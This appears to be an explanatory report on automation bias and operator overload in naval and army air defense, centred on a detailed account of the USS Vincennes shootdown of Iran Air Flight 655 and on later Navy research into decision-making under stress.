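# Automation bias and operator overload in military identification and engagement decisions

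## What does a combat crew have to decide, and where does automation come in?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Operator overload occurs when a task demands more than a person can give. In air defense, either one can lead a crew to fire a missile at the wrong aircraft. A crew on a warship or at a missile battery has minutes or seconds to work out what each symbol on a screen represents, and then has to decide whether to shoot. US crews mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet in 2003, and a US Navy fighter in 2024.

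A warship's combat crew works in the combat information center, a room of consoles that display sensor data and control the weapons. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes a computer model of this team, built after interviews with five air-defense specialists. The modeled team has eleven members and serves on a cruiser that coordinates air defense for a carrier and its escorts. Some members run sensors or the data networks, some weigh the evidence and give orders, and one fires the missiles, with software assisting at nearly every step.

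### One aircraft, from first radar return to launch

Suppose an unidentified aircraft flies toward the cruiser at 500 knots. The ship's radar sends out pulses, and software searches the returning echoes for anything that moves like an object in flight. A sailor called the radar systems controller operates the radar and monitors its performance. Rain, clutter or an aircraft's small size can hide it from the radar, and clutter can also produce an echo where there is no aircraft. In Calfee and Rowe's model, heavy clutter cuts the chance of detection by 10 percent.

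Once the echoes form a consistent path, the software opens a track, which is a running record with a number, position, course, speed and altitude. From then on the crew works with the track, not the aircraft itself. Crew members refer to it by number, so a person who misremembers the number may describe one aircraft while the rest of the team looks at another. The software can also delete tracks that meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as those caused by weather. If the crew sets those criteria too broadly, a real aircraft can disappear from the screen.

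Some tracks reach the ship over data links, which are networks that ships, aircraft and ground units use to share tracks. The main ones in Calfee and Rowe's account are Link 16 and the older Link 11, and a sailor called the tactical information coordinator operates them. The links let the crew know about aircraft far beyond the reach of the ship's own radar. They also spread wrong labels as quickly as correct ones, and two units that measure the same aircraft slightly differently may report it as two aircraft.

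The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits a coded radio query, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military aircraft can answer in encrypted modes that an enemy cannot easily imitate, while airliners answer in civil modes that any air traffic controller can read. An identification supervisor sends the query, or the software sends it automatically to every track inside a chosen area. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be hostile, its transponder may be off, broken or loaded with the wrong codes, or the ship's own equipment may have failed.

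In a 1991 training manual quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the Navy warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction and advised crews to send aircraft to the contact. If time was short, however, it instructed them that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A missing IFF reply therefore carries much more weight when the crew has one minute than when it has ten.

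While the query goes out, the crew checks whether the aircraft is following a published air route and whether it took off from a civil airport or a military base. An electronic warfare officer adds evidence from a receiver that detects radar emissions, since a fighter's radar transmits differently from an airliner's. Calfee and Rowe draw on work by Liebhaber and Smith, who found that naval officers match contacts against mental templates built from 22 factors. Emissions, course, speed, altitude, point of origin and IFF mode were among the most promising. The software supplies many of these values, but in manual identification a person does the matching. An airliner may leave late or stray from its route, and a military aircraft may fly at an airliner's speed and height, so a crew that already expects an attack can often find details that fit one.

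If the aircraft is still unidentified, the identification supervisor calls it by radio, first to ask who it is and then to warn it away. In one sample setting of Calfee and Rowe's model, the query goes out at 30 nautical miles and the warning at 20. An aircraft flying toward the ship at 500 knots is 3.6 minutes away at the query and 2.4 minutes away at the warning, so its pilot has 72 seconds to answer before the warning. The pilot may be listening to another frequency, or may hear the call and not realize that the ship is addressing him. In either case, the crew hears no reply and has to decide how much weight to give the silence.

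The track then needs an identity label, which in the model can be friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. A person can assign the label, or software can assign it from location, speed, course and the IFF response. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator manages this process, and the force tactical action officer, who controls air defense for the whole group, makes the major classifications. A label reduces a lot of uncertain evidence to one word and one symbol, so people who join later see the symbol without the doubts behind it. Calfee and Rowe mention research on naval teams in which decision makers kept their first threat assessment to the end, whatever new information arrived. The model's simulated team also becomes more likely to choose "suspect" or "hostile" as the threat level rises.

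Software can now rank tracks by threat and alert the crew to the dangerous ones. The force anti-air warfare coordinator decides how to respond, for example by sending a friendly fighter to the contact or ordering a particular ship to engage it with missiles. An error at this stage usually began earlier. The ranking relies on each track's label and measurements, so an airliner mislabeled as hostile and flying inbound can rise to the top of the list even if every calculation is correct.

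Finally, the missile systems supervisor fires when ordered. In the model, each missile has a 0.70 chance of hitting, and the ship may launch two at a target. If the two chances are independent, at least one missile hits 91 percent of the time. Calfee and Rowe simplified their equipment figures to avoid classified data, so the 91 percent does not describe any real weapon, but a crew that fires at the wrong target cannot count on missing it.

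### Who may fire, and when

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, and against whom, a force may use its weapons. *ATP 3-01.8*, a U.S. Army manual on air-defense techniques, makes commanders at every level responsible for keeping their soldiers within these rules and the law of war. Kahn and colleagues list several related controls, including criteria for self-defense, airspace control orders and the weapon control status, which has three settings. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. Whether a crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft can therefore change from one day to the next. A crew can follow the rules exactly and still kill the wrong people, because it applies them to the identity it believes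 the aircraft has.

Commanders also choose how many human actions are required between a decision and a launch. The Navy training notes in *Weapon Posture 1*, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, describe a setting in which the firing devices are installed, few operator actions remain before launch, and the command may allow automatic tracking and engagement. Even then, the crew has to switch the system to a more tactical mode before anything can fire. Across the US military, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems (Scharre, 2023).

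### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis is the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a centralized, automated system that covers everything "from detection to kill," with a radar that can search, guide missiles and track more than 100 targets at once. Crews control much of it through rules that set an automatic action for any target that meets specified conditions. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* calls these rules doctrine statements.

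Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system against aircraft and missiles. In its 1987 manual, the Army called Patriot its first fully automated, software-driven air-defense artillery weapon and listed up to 192 ready-to-fire missiles per battalion. Kahn and colleagues compare the modes of the two systems as follows.

| Mode | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | A sailor evaluates the track and assigns its label | A soldier evaluates the track and assigns its label |
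| Automatic identification | Software sends IFF queries, labels tracks and removes false ones, under separate rules that the crew switches on | Software labels the track from its location, speed, IFF response and emissions |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Software picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, which fires | Software picks out and ranks threatening targets, and the crew fires |
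| Automatic engagement | Software fires at targets that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | Software fires at targets that meet set conditions unless a person stops it |

Identification and engagement have separate settings, so a Patriot crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. A soldier then presses the button for every launch, but software has already classified the target as an enemy. The soldier's control over the shot depends on having the time, data and inclination to question that classification.

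In both systems the automation follows fixed rules. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, stresses that engineers can trace why rule-based software produced an output, whereas developers train machine-learning systems on data and cannot reliably predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Navy STP, which helps small companies move their research into Navy use, describes a project to build a learning agent for Aegis that would help watchstanders in the combat information center keep track of the battlespace.

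### Four stages that a machine can take over

Human-factors researchers divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages. The machine can gather information, as a radar does when searching the sky. It can analyze that information, for instance by using speed, course and IFF data to label a track. It can choose an action by recommending a target or a weapon, and it can carry the action out by launching. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An Aegis crew that labels tracks by hand still depends on a highly automated radar, and a crew that fully controls the launch may have almost no control over the analysis.

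The stage at which automation helps affects the kind of mistake people make. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review in which people tended to over-rely on an aid more when it recommended a specific action than when it only supported the analysis. An operator advised to engage track 12 has less to think about than one who is shown the track's altitude.

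Calfee and Rowe argue that air defense requires human judgment because geography, weather and tactics vary so widely, and that full automation would be dangerous. A companion paper, *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, takes the same view but describes a clear use for decision aids that summarize information. As a result, the operator increasingly monitors the machine as it does the work.

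### Relying on the machine too much, or too little

Psychologists call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when necessary. A Patriot operator, for example, watches as software labels and ranks tracks, and acts only to approve or stop a shot. Aviation has also moved toward supervisory control. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the climb angle more safely than they would.

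A supervisor needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what it will do next. An officer has it if she knows that the contact to the north is a tanker returning to the carrier and will turn to land in two minutes. Workload is the demand of a task relative to what the person can handle. Overload occurs when the demand exceeds that capacity, as when a sailor must query six unknown aircraft, answer two radio circuits and brief a superior within the same minute.

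Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a crew ignores an incoming attack aircraft that the software never marked as a threat, although its course and speed are on the display. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence, as when a crew fires at a track labeled hostile although the civil IFF code on the same screen points to an airliner. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, and adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

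Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias as requiring contrary evidence, so a crew that follows a false label with nothing available to contradict it has bad information, not a bias. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the airliner example, a crew that never looks at the IFF code shows the weak form, and a crew that reads the code and still believes the label shows the strong form. Displaying the code more prominently might help the first crew but would do little for the second.

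Automation complacency is close to the weak form. It means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, as when an operator reviews the labels once an hour although the software gets one wrong every ten minutes. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer who saw the software mislabel a helicopter last week might overrule its correct "friendly" label today, although the software is right more often than he is. In air defense, this mistake can kill people, as can trusting a wrong "hostile" label.

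### Two failures that feed each other

Relying too much on a machine and having too much to process are different failures, although both can lead an operator to take the same action. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. If an operator has four seconds to approve a target and the contrary evidence takes twenty seconds to find, the fault lies with whoever designed the job. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but the two failures are hard to separate in practice. The same paper lists workload and time constraints among the factors that affect how much automation bias occurs, and Kahn and colleagues think that such pressures can reduce the bias or make it worse. An investigator who finds that a crew did not check a label may be unable to tell whether the crew could have checked it.

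Overload also makes operators rely more on automation. A busy operator has to drop something, and cross-checking the software's labels is the easiest task to drop, because the labels are usually right and nobody notices a skipped check. Reliance can in turn cause overload. An operator who has let the software maintain the tactical picture for an hour knows less about each track than one who built the picture himself. If a label then looks wrong, he has to reconstruct the contact's history in a few seconds, when he is already busiest.

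Overload does not always make a crew defer to automation. An overloaded crew may fail to take in correct data on its displays and act on a crew member's mistaken report instead. The crew may never have considered the system's data, even if its decision looks to an observer like distrust of the system.

The two failures also call for different remedies. More automation can relieve an overloaded crew, but it gives a trusting crew more output to accept without checking. A mandatory human check is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, but Perry World House warns that keeping a person in the loop can add to the mental load of people already under stress.

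## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down a climbing airliner that its crew reported as a diving fighter?

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, for a flight to Dubai. It was climbing along its assigned air route and sending a civil IFF code. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them.

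The US military inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, checked the crew's testimony against the ship's Aegis tapes (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*). The tapes recorded the position, speed, altitude and IFF replies of every track, second by second, and the buttons that most operators pressed. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ran a separate fact-finding investigation, which its Council considered in December 1988. All times below are Iranian local time (GMT+3:30).

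### Why the crew expected an attack

The year before, the opposite mistake had led to 37 American deaths. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles, apparently in error. The Stark's crew knew the aircraft was there, but Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and they did not fire.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the consequences of the attack on the USS Stark in an endorsement attached to Fogarty's report. The United States revised its rules of engagement and emphasized to commanders in the Gulf that they could respond before anyone shot at them. It also warned pilots that ignoring a warship's calls could put their aircraft at risk. Fogarty listed the thought of the Stark among the pressures on Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes.

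Orders of this kind make a crew more willing to fire at anything it cannot identify. This protects the ship but leads to more mistaken shots, unless crews also get better at telling attackers from other traffic. American ships in the Gulf had little to help them do that. They received their first list of airline departures on 28 June 1988, five days before the shootdown, and Fogarty judged that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean.

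Intelligence reports meanwhile drew attention to F-14s. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and commanders had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. A less censored copy of Fogarty's report lists F-14 patrols from the base on each of the eight days before the shootdown. The patrols began at 10:30 a.m. on 1 and 2 July, and Flight 655 took off at 10:17 a.m. on 3 July.

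In the month to 2 July, American ships issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A sailor could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was probably military. But the count left out the many airliners that nobody had any reason to challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in one week that July.

### Take-off during a gunfight

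The crew was already fighting when the airliner took off. At 09:45 Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and at 10:13 the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, a finding that appears only in the less censored copy of Fogarty's report. One of the cruiser's two main guns jammed at 10:20, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information center during the turn.

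Bandar Abbas serves both airliners and the Iranian air force. When Flight 655 left at 10:17, the cruiser's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labeled its track "unknown assumed enemy." The fault lay in a standing order that required this label for every track from Iran. The label gave no information about this aircraft, but it put the word "enemy" on the consoles from the first minute. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later set out to correct the order.

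The ship's identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track appeared. Flight 655 had been due to leave at 09:50 and the next airliner at 12:40, so a 10:17 take-off matched no entry unless he allowed for a delay. Failing to do so was partly the crew's error, but the procedure made that mistake more likely because a printed timetable cannot show that a flight is running late.

Controllers on shore knew which plane they had cleared and what code it was sending. The Vincennes had no way to hear the airliner's calls with those controllers, ICAO's investigators found, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. According to Fogarty, each ship in the Gulf had only one suitable radio and kept it on the international distress frequency. Changing the radio's preset channels could take an hour.

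The data link added a complication because its procedure for assigning track numbers allowed a number the Vincennes crew had just been using to be reassigned to a different plane. The Vincennes first shared the airliner with other ships as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles to the northeast, shared it as track 4131. By 10:18 the Aegis software, working as designed, had correctly recognized that both reports described one aircraft and kept the number 4131. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

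### An IFF reply from the wrong aircraft

At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14. He had seen a military IFF reply on the remote control indicator, which displayed replies from one chosen patch of sky. An operator could aim the device at a selected track, but it did not follow the track afterwards. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved toward the ship, but the device kept collecting replies from the area around the airfield.

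Military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. That morning the air over the Gulf formed a duct, a layer that bends radio waves along the surface and carries them much farther than usual. A reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, appeared on the device once or perhaps twice. Its code was 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computers also queried the airliner every minute and attached the replies to its track. From take-off until the missiles hit, they recorded only the civil reply, Mode III with code 6760.

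Much of the blame for this error lies with the device's design. The device stayed aimed at one place after the aircraft an operator had selected moved on, so it could display a reply from that place beside the selected aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy make it follow the selected track. The supervisor shares the blame, because he could have re-aimed the device by hand or compared its reading with the main console. Fogarty also asked for a review of IFF operators' training.

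The crew may have suspected a fighter before the false reply. Several crew members remembered hearing of an F-14 or an F-4 taking off at 10:17, and some thought the report came from the ship's signals intelligence room. The sailor on duty there denied reporting an F-14. Memories of the IFF codes are also unreliable, as several men recalled the airliner's civil code as 6675 but the tapes show 6760 throughout.

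Whatever its origin, the label spread quickly. One crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen that the captain and his advisers used. Crist wrote that this entry formed a "positive, authoritative identification." Anyone who looked up now saw it on an Aegis display, although a shipmate had entered it. Rogers's chief adviser on air defense told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from another ship, that an F-14 was approaching. The crew intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn it first.

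### Warnings without an answer

The cruiser had begun calling the aircraft at 10:19. Five warnings went out on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, the last of those from the Sides. The Navy had briefed ships arriving in the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer calls on the military frequency. The pilot could have heard the calls on the international frequency, but Fogarty thought he was probably not listening, because he was busy climbing and talking to controllers. Crowe called the failure to monitor that frequency negligent. ICAO (1989) found that the flight crew was properly certificated and qualified, with no sign that anyone was unfit to fly.

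Even a pilot who heard the calls might not have known they were meant for him. The cruiser addressed an "unknown aircraft" by course, speed and position. According to the Los Angeles Times, ICAO found that only one request was coded for the airliner. That was probably the call from the Sides, which included the code 6760 and came about a minute before the launch. The fault lay mainly in the procedure. Fogarty called the standard wording ambiguous and proposed new wording that would begin with the aircraft's IFF code.

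The airliner's silence could also easily have looked more threatening because a military aircraft had recently answered a challenge from the Vincennes. The pilot of an Iranian P-3 patrol plane, flying about 60 miles to the west, had replied that he was on a search mission and would stay clear. The Vincennes crew suspected that the P-3 was passing the ship's position to an attacker.

Some people did think the aircraft might be an airliner. At 10:21 an officer on the Vincennes saw the track climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR," Navy shorthand for commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. On the Sides, two crew members judged the contact to be a "Haj" flight, as ships' crews often called this service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not recall hearing them. The captain of the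 Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat. It was due to pass his ship at a distance, it was emitting no radar signals, and he knew that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His position was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not flying straight at him.

### A climb on the tapes and a dive on the voice circuit

The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45. In its own warnings, the crew had put the climbing aircraft at 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 10,000 at 10:22. Then, when the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator announced on an internal voice circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Other crew members later testified that they remembered a descent too.

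| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude that a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The operator who gave the figures for 25 and 10 miles described 7,800 feet in testimony as a figure "I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The tapes show that the airliner climbed 1,720 feet between 16 and 10 miles, or about 290 feet per mile, but according to Crist, the coordinator reported that it was dropping 1,000 feet per mile.

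Fogarty considered whether distance had been confused with altitude. The coordinator may have read out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or he may have swapped the two figures on his console. At the start of 10:24 the airliner was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet. Both numbers began with 12 and the distance was falling, which makes either mistake easier to believe. The display made such a mistake possible because it showed altitude as a bare figure, with no arrow for up or down, and listeners on the crowded voice circuit had little chance to query what they heard.

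Errors of memory may explain some of the remaining discrepancy. The airliner's wreckage fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had seen that altitude but remembered seeing it earlier than he did. The coordinator spoke on internal circuits that are not on the ship's list of recorded circuits, so accounts of the timing and wording of his reports depend on what people remembered.

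The recycled track number is another possible explanation. At 10:22 one operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474, which by then belonged to the distant friendly plane, and saw it flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes never show it above about 385 before the missiles hit. The similar speeds suggest that the crew may have confused the two tracks, but the operator had track 4474 selected for only five seconds, and the friendly plane was at 11,900 feet. Fogarty found that no mix-up of tracks on the data link had occurred.

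### Scenario fulfilment

Because the testimony and the tapes differed so widely, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had closed and suggested scenario fulfilment, in which a person reads ambiguous or contrary data as confirming an event he already expects. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty wrote that the tactical information coordinator had made an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario." The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacker would be expected to descend. He also thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defense was weak and inexperienced, so he took it on himself to update the commanders at every gap in the radio traffic.

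Expectation fits his behavior, but it does not by itself explain why the error began at 15 miles. He had accepted the F-14 label by 10:20, yet the altitude reports stayed correct for more than three minutes afterwards. Growing stress near the point of firing might explain the timing, as might distance and altitude becoming easy to confuse then. Three other crew members supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached the same belief independently, so one man's misreading may have spread to the others.

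Fogarty recommended studying stress on crews of highly automated warships. In October 1988 psychologists testified to Congress about displays and stress, and a Navy research programme on decisions under stress followed. Crowe tried out a mock-up of the Aegis consoles and concluded that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The large screens could show an aircraft's identity, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To see whether the contact was climbing, Rogers or his adviser had to look away at a small text display and compare altitude figures over time. Crowe wanted the large screen to show the word "ascending" or "descending".

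### The decision to fire

Rogers first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered a more immediate danger. He held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that an attacking fighter might emit. By the time it was 10 miles away, it was within range to fire the Maverick missiles that Iran was known to have. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, the ship's missiles launched 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

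Other operators were struggling with the consoles. The less censored copy of Fogarty's report shows that the missile supervisor pressed the button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar. The system rejected the requests because the air-defense coordinator had not completed his part of the authorization. The coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the post, repeatedly pressed "engage" when the screen prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The errors came from training and a confusing sequence of prompts. They did not change the outcome, but they suggest that he had little attention left for checking the track.

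The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought that it "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and the crew would have kept treating any unidentified contact from Iran as hostile. Crowe said at his news conference that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that standard, the crew needed evidence that the airliner was harmless, and almost nothing on their consoles could have provided it. Crist's view seems closer to the testimony, since Rogers had already held his fire once when a sign of attack was missing.

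The crew's version also shaped the first public account. That evening the crew reported an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. In his early statements, Crowe described a diving aircraft outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

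### Did Aegis correctly identify an airliner?

Aegis measured Flight 655 correctly but never labeled it a civil aircraft. It recorded a steady climb, a speed that never exceeded about 385 knots before impact, and the civil code 6760. Operators who selected the track could see the current values on their consoles. The Navy's record does not support the claim by some recent writers that Aegis "correctly identified" the flight as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

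People assigned the only identities attached to Flight 655's track, "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14." The less censored copy of Fogarty's report describes the automatic identification rule in force that day, which would have labeled a track "assumed enemy" if it was above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 was far below both limits. The software did mark the track as tactically significant at 10:18, but that mark set its priority and did not identify it. Fogarty also found that no target set off an automatic alert, although one of the listed alerts was for inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles, which seems to describe the airliner.

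The data also did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Iranian military planes sometimes sent civil codes and followed airline routes, and the observed speeds of F-14s on patrol, 350 to 400 knots, overlapped with the usual climbing speed of an Airbus. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Fogarty came closest to the recent claim with his opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, but that is a judgment about what a person could have inferred from correct measurements.

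### Was it automation bias?

Navy leaders had feared that the case would discredit Aegis, but the leaked findings blamed the operators, Time reported in *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Fogarty called the system's performance excellent and said that it had functioned as designed. Yet he also recommended changes to the IFF device and the large screen, which suggests that human error was not the whole explanation and that the design may have been poorly suited to a crew with three minutes to decide.

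The F-14 report involved some automation bias, because the supervisor accepted a reading from one machine although the main console showed no military reply. But the reading was a raw signal from another aircraft, and the system never recommended that he call the track an F-14. The lack of a military reply was also weak contrary evidence, since it does not rule out a military aircraft. Less's approval is perhaps a better example. He had no usable live data of his own, and Fogarty listed confidence in the capability of Aegis among the reasons he agreed, but the F-14 identification had not come from Aegis.

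The shouted reports of a descent contradicted Aegis's data, but this is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion. Aegis gave no advice on whether to fire, and there is no evidence that Rogers or his air-defense adviser compared the reports with the recorded altitude. Investigators could not recover the two men's console actions, so the tapes don't show what they looked at. The adviser explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." He had worked with those people and considered them reliable.

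On balance, the shootdown happened because the crew trusted one another's reports too much when nobody had the time or the assigned duty to check them, not because of automation bias or its opposite. Rogers had changed the usual organization before the ship reached the Gulf, which Fogarty thought left the regular air-defense coordinator as little more than a console operator. The adviser who took over the air picture also had to report on both the air and surface battles by radio. Crist noted that a quick look at the console directly in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing.

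## What do time pressure, stress and too many contacts do to a crew?

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program to study how officers decide whether to fire and what would help them. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the attack on the Stark as a second reason for the program. Telling crews to shoot sooner or to wait longer would have made one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so the program had to help officers tell an attacker from a harmless aircraft.

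Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, describes a joint effort by a Navy research center in San Diego and a Navy training center in Orlando, sponsored by the Office of Naval Technology. The researchers first measured how well experienced officers did with their existing consoles, then tested new displays and training methods on naval teams.

### Twelve officers in a simulated combat information center

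The laboratory in San Diego had six stations that imitated consoles on an Aegis cruiser. Twelve active-duty officers took part in pairs, one as the ship's commanding officer and the other as the tactical action officer. Other Navy personnel played four supporting roles, including the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator. The test measured only the two officers who make the decisions.

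Each pair had about 90 minutes of orientation, then worked through four scenarios of roughly 25 minutes each. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts that mattered, plus background traffic. Aircraft of uncertain origin and intent flew toward the cruiser or a ship it was protecting, and might not answer warnings.

The designers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous. According to Hutchins and colleagues, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many fly between those heights. Threatening and harmless aircraft also overlap in speed, course and radar emissions. An officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to identify a contact, and any two or three of them might not be enough.

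The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could lead to loss of life or serious political embarrassment. The mean across the six teams and four scenarios was 14 such errors, with a range of nine to 22. On average, the officers took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required. Three Navy experts ranked the error counts and agreed closely, with a score of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

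Most of the errors were failures to act, such as not issuing a required warning or taking no defensive step when an approaching aircraft came close enough to fire its weapons. The other large group involved lost situation awareness. In that group, 29 percent of the errors were incorrect warnings, many of them to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace. Only 3 percent (two cases) were incorrect engagements. In both, the officers fired at a Mirage F-1 fighter after skipping a step, such as identifying or warning it, and the aircraft may still have been a proper target, so the test is better evidence about forgotten steps than about mistaken shootings.

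Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the limits of attention and working memory, which holds the few facts a person is using at a given moment. The consoles displayed current values as text, so to notice that contact 7022 was descending, an officer had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with its current 10,000. In that minute he might be switching among three or four contacts, each with up to a dozen items that could change. He also had to remember which aircraft the team had warned and how each had responded. Some officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, and others confused one contact with another.

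The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of errors and from earlier psychology research. They report totals for scenarios that were both busy and ambiguous, without separating the effects of the two. An officer with plenty of time might still have misjudged some of those aircraft.

### How experts decide without comparing options

Textbook decision-making methods would have been too slow for these officers. In a classical analysis, a person lists every option, chooses and weights the criteria that matter, scores each option and picks the highest total. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues wanted to know how people decide when they have only a minute.

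*Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) describes a study of urban fire crew commanders, based on interviews and observations from more than 30 difficult incidents. The commanders made over 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute, while conditions changed an average of five times per incident. The researchers had expected the commanders to quickly compare two or three options, but the commanders said they had not compared options at all.

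Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from 156 decision points. In the model, a decision begins when an experienced person recognizes a situation as typical of a kind he has met before. An officer might see an aircraft leave a military airfield, turn toward the ship and accelerate, and recognize the start of an attack run because he has seen the same pattern in exercises.

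A person who recognizes a situation immediately has an expectation of what will happen next, cues to watch, sensible goals, and an action that usually works. The officer expects the aircraft to switch on its attack radar, so he watches for emissions. He wants to protect the ship without starting a war by accident, and the usual action is to issue a warning.

If the situation is clear, he acts immediately. If it is unclear or does not match his expectations, he reassesses it. He may look for a pattern that fits better, or build a story to explain facts that fit no pattern.

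Sometimes a decision-maker understands the situation but doubts that the typical action will work. He then imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If it works, he does it. If he finds a flaw, he tries to repair it, and if he cannot, he considers the next most typical action in the same way. He takes the first workable option, even if a better one exists, because the harm from the delay in finding the best one could outweigh the benefit.

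Naval officers describe their decisions in much the same way. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about problems they had faced at sea for *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*. The interviews covered 14 incidents involving 183 decisions. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) later brought the research to a wider audience in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*.

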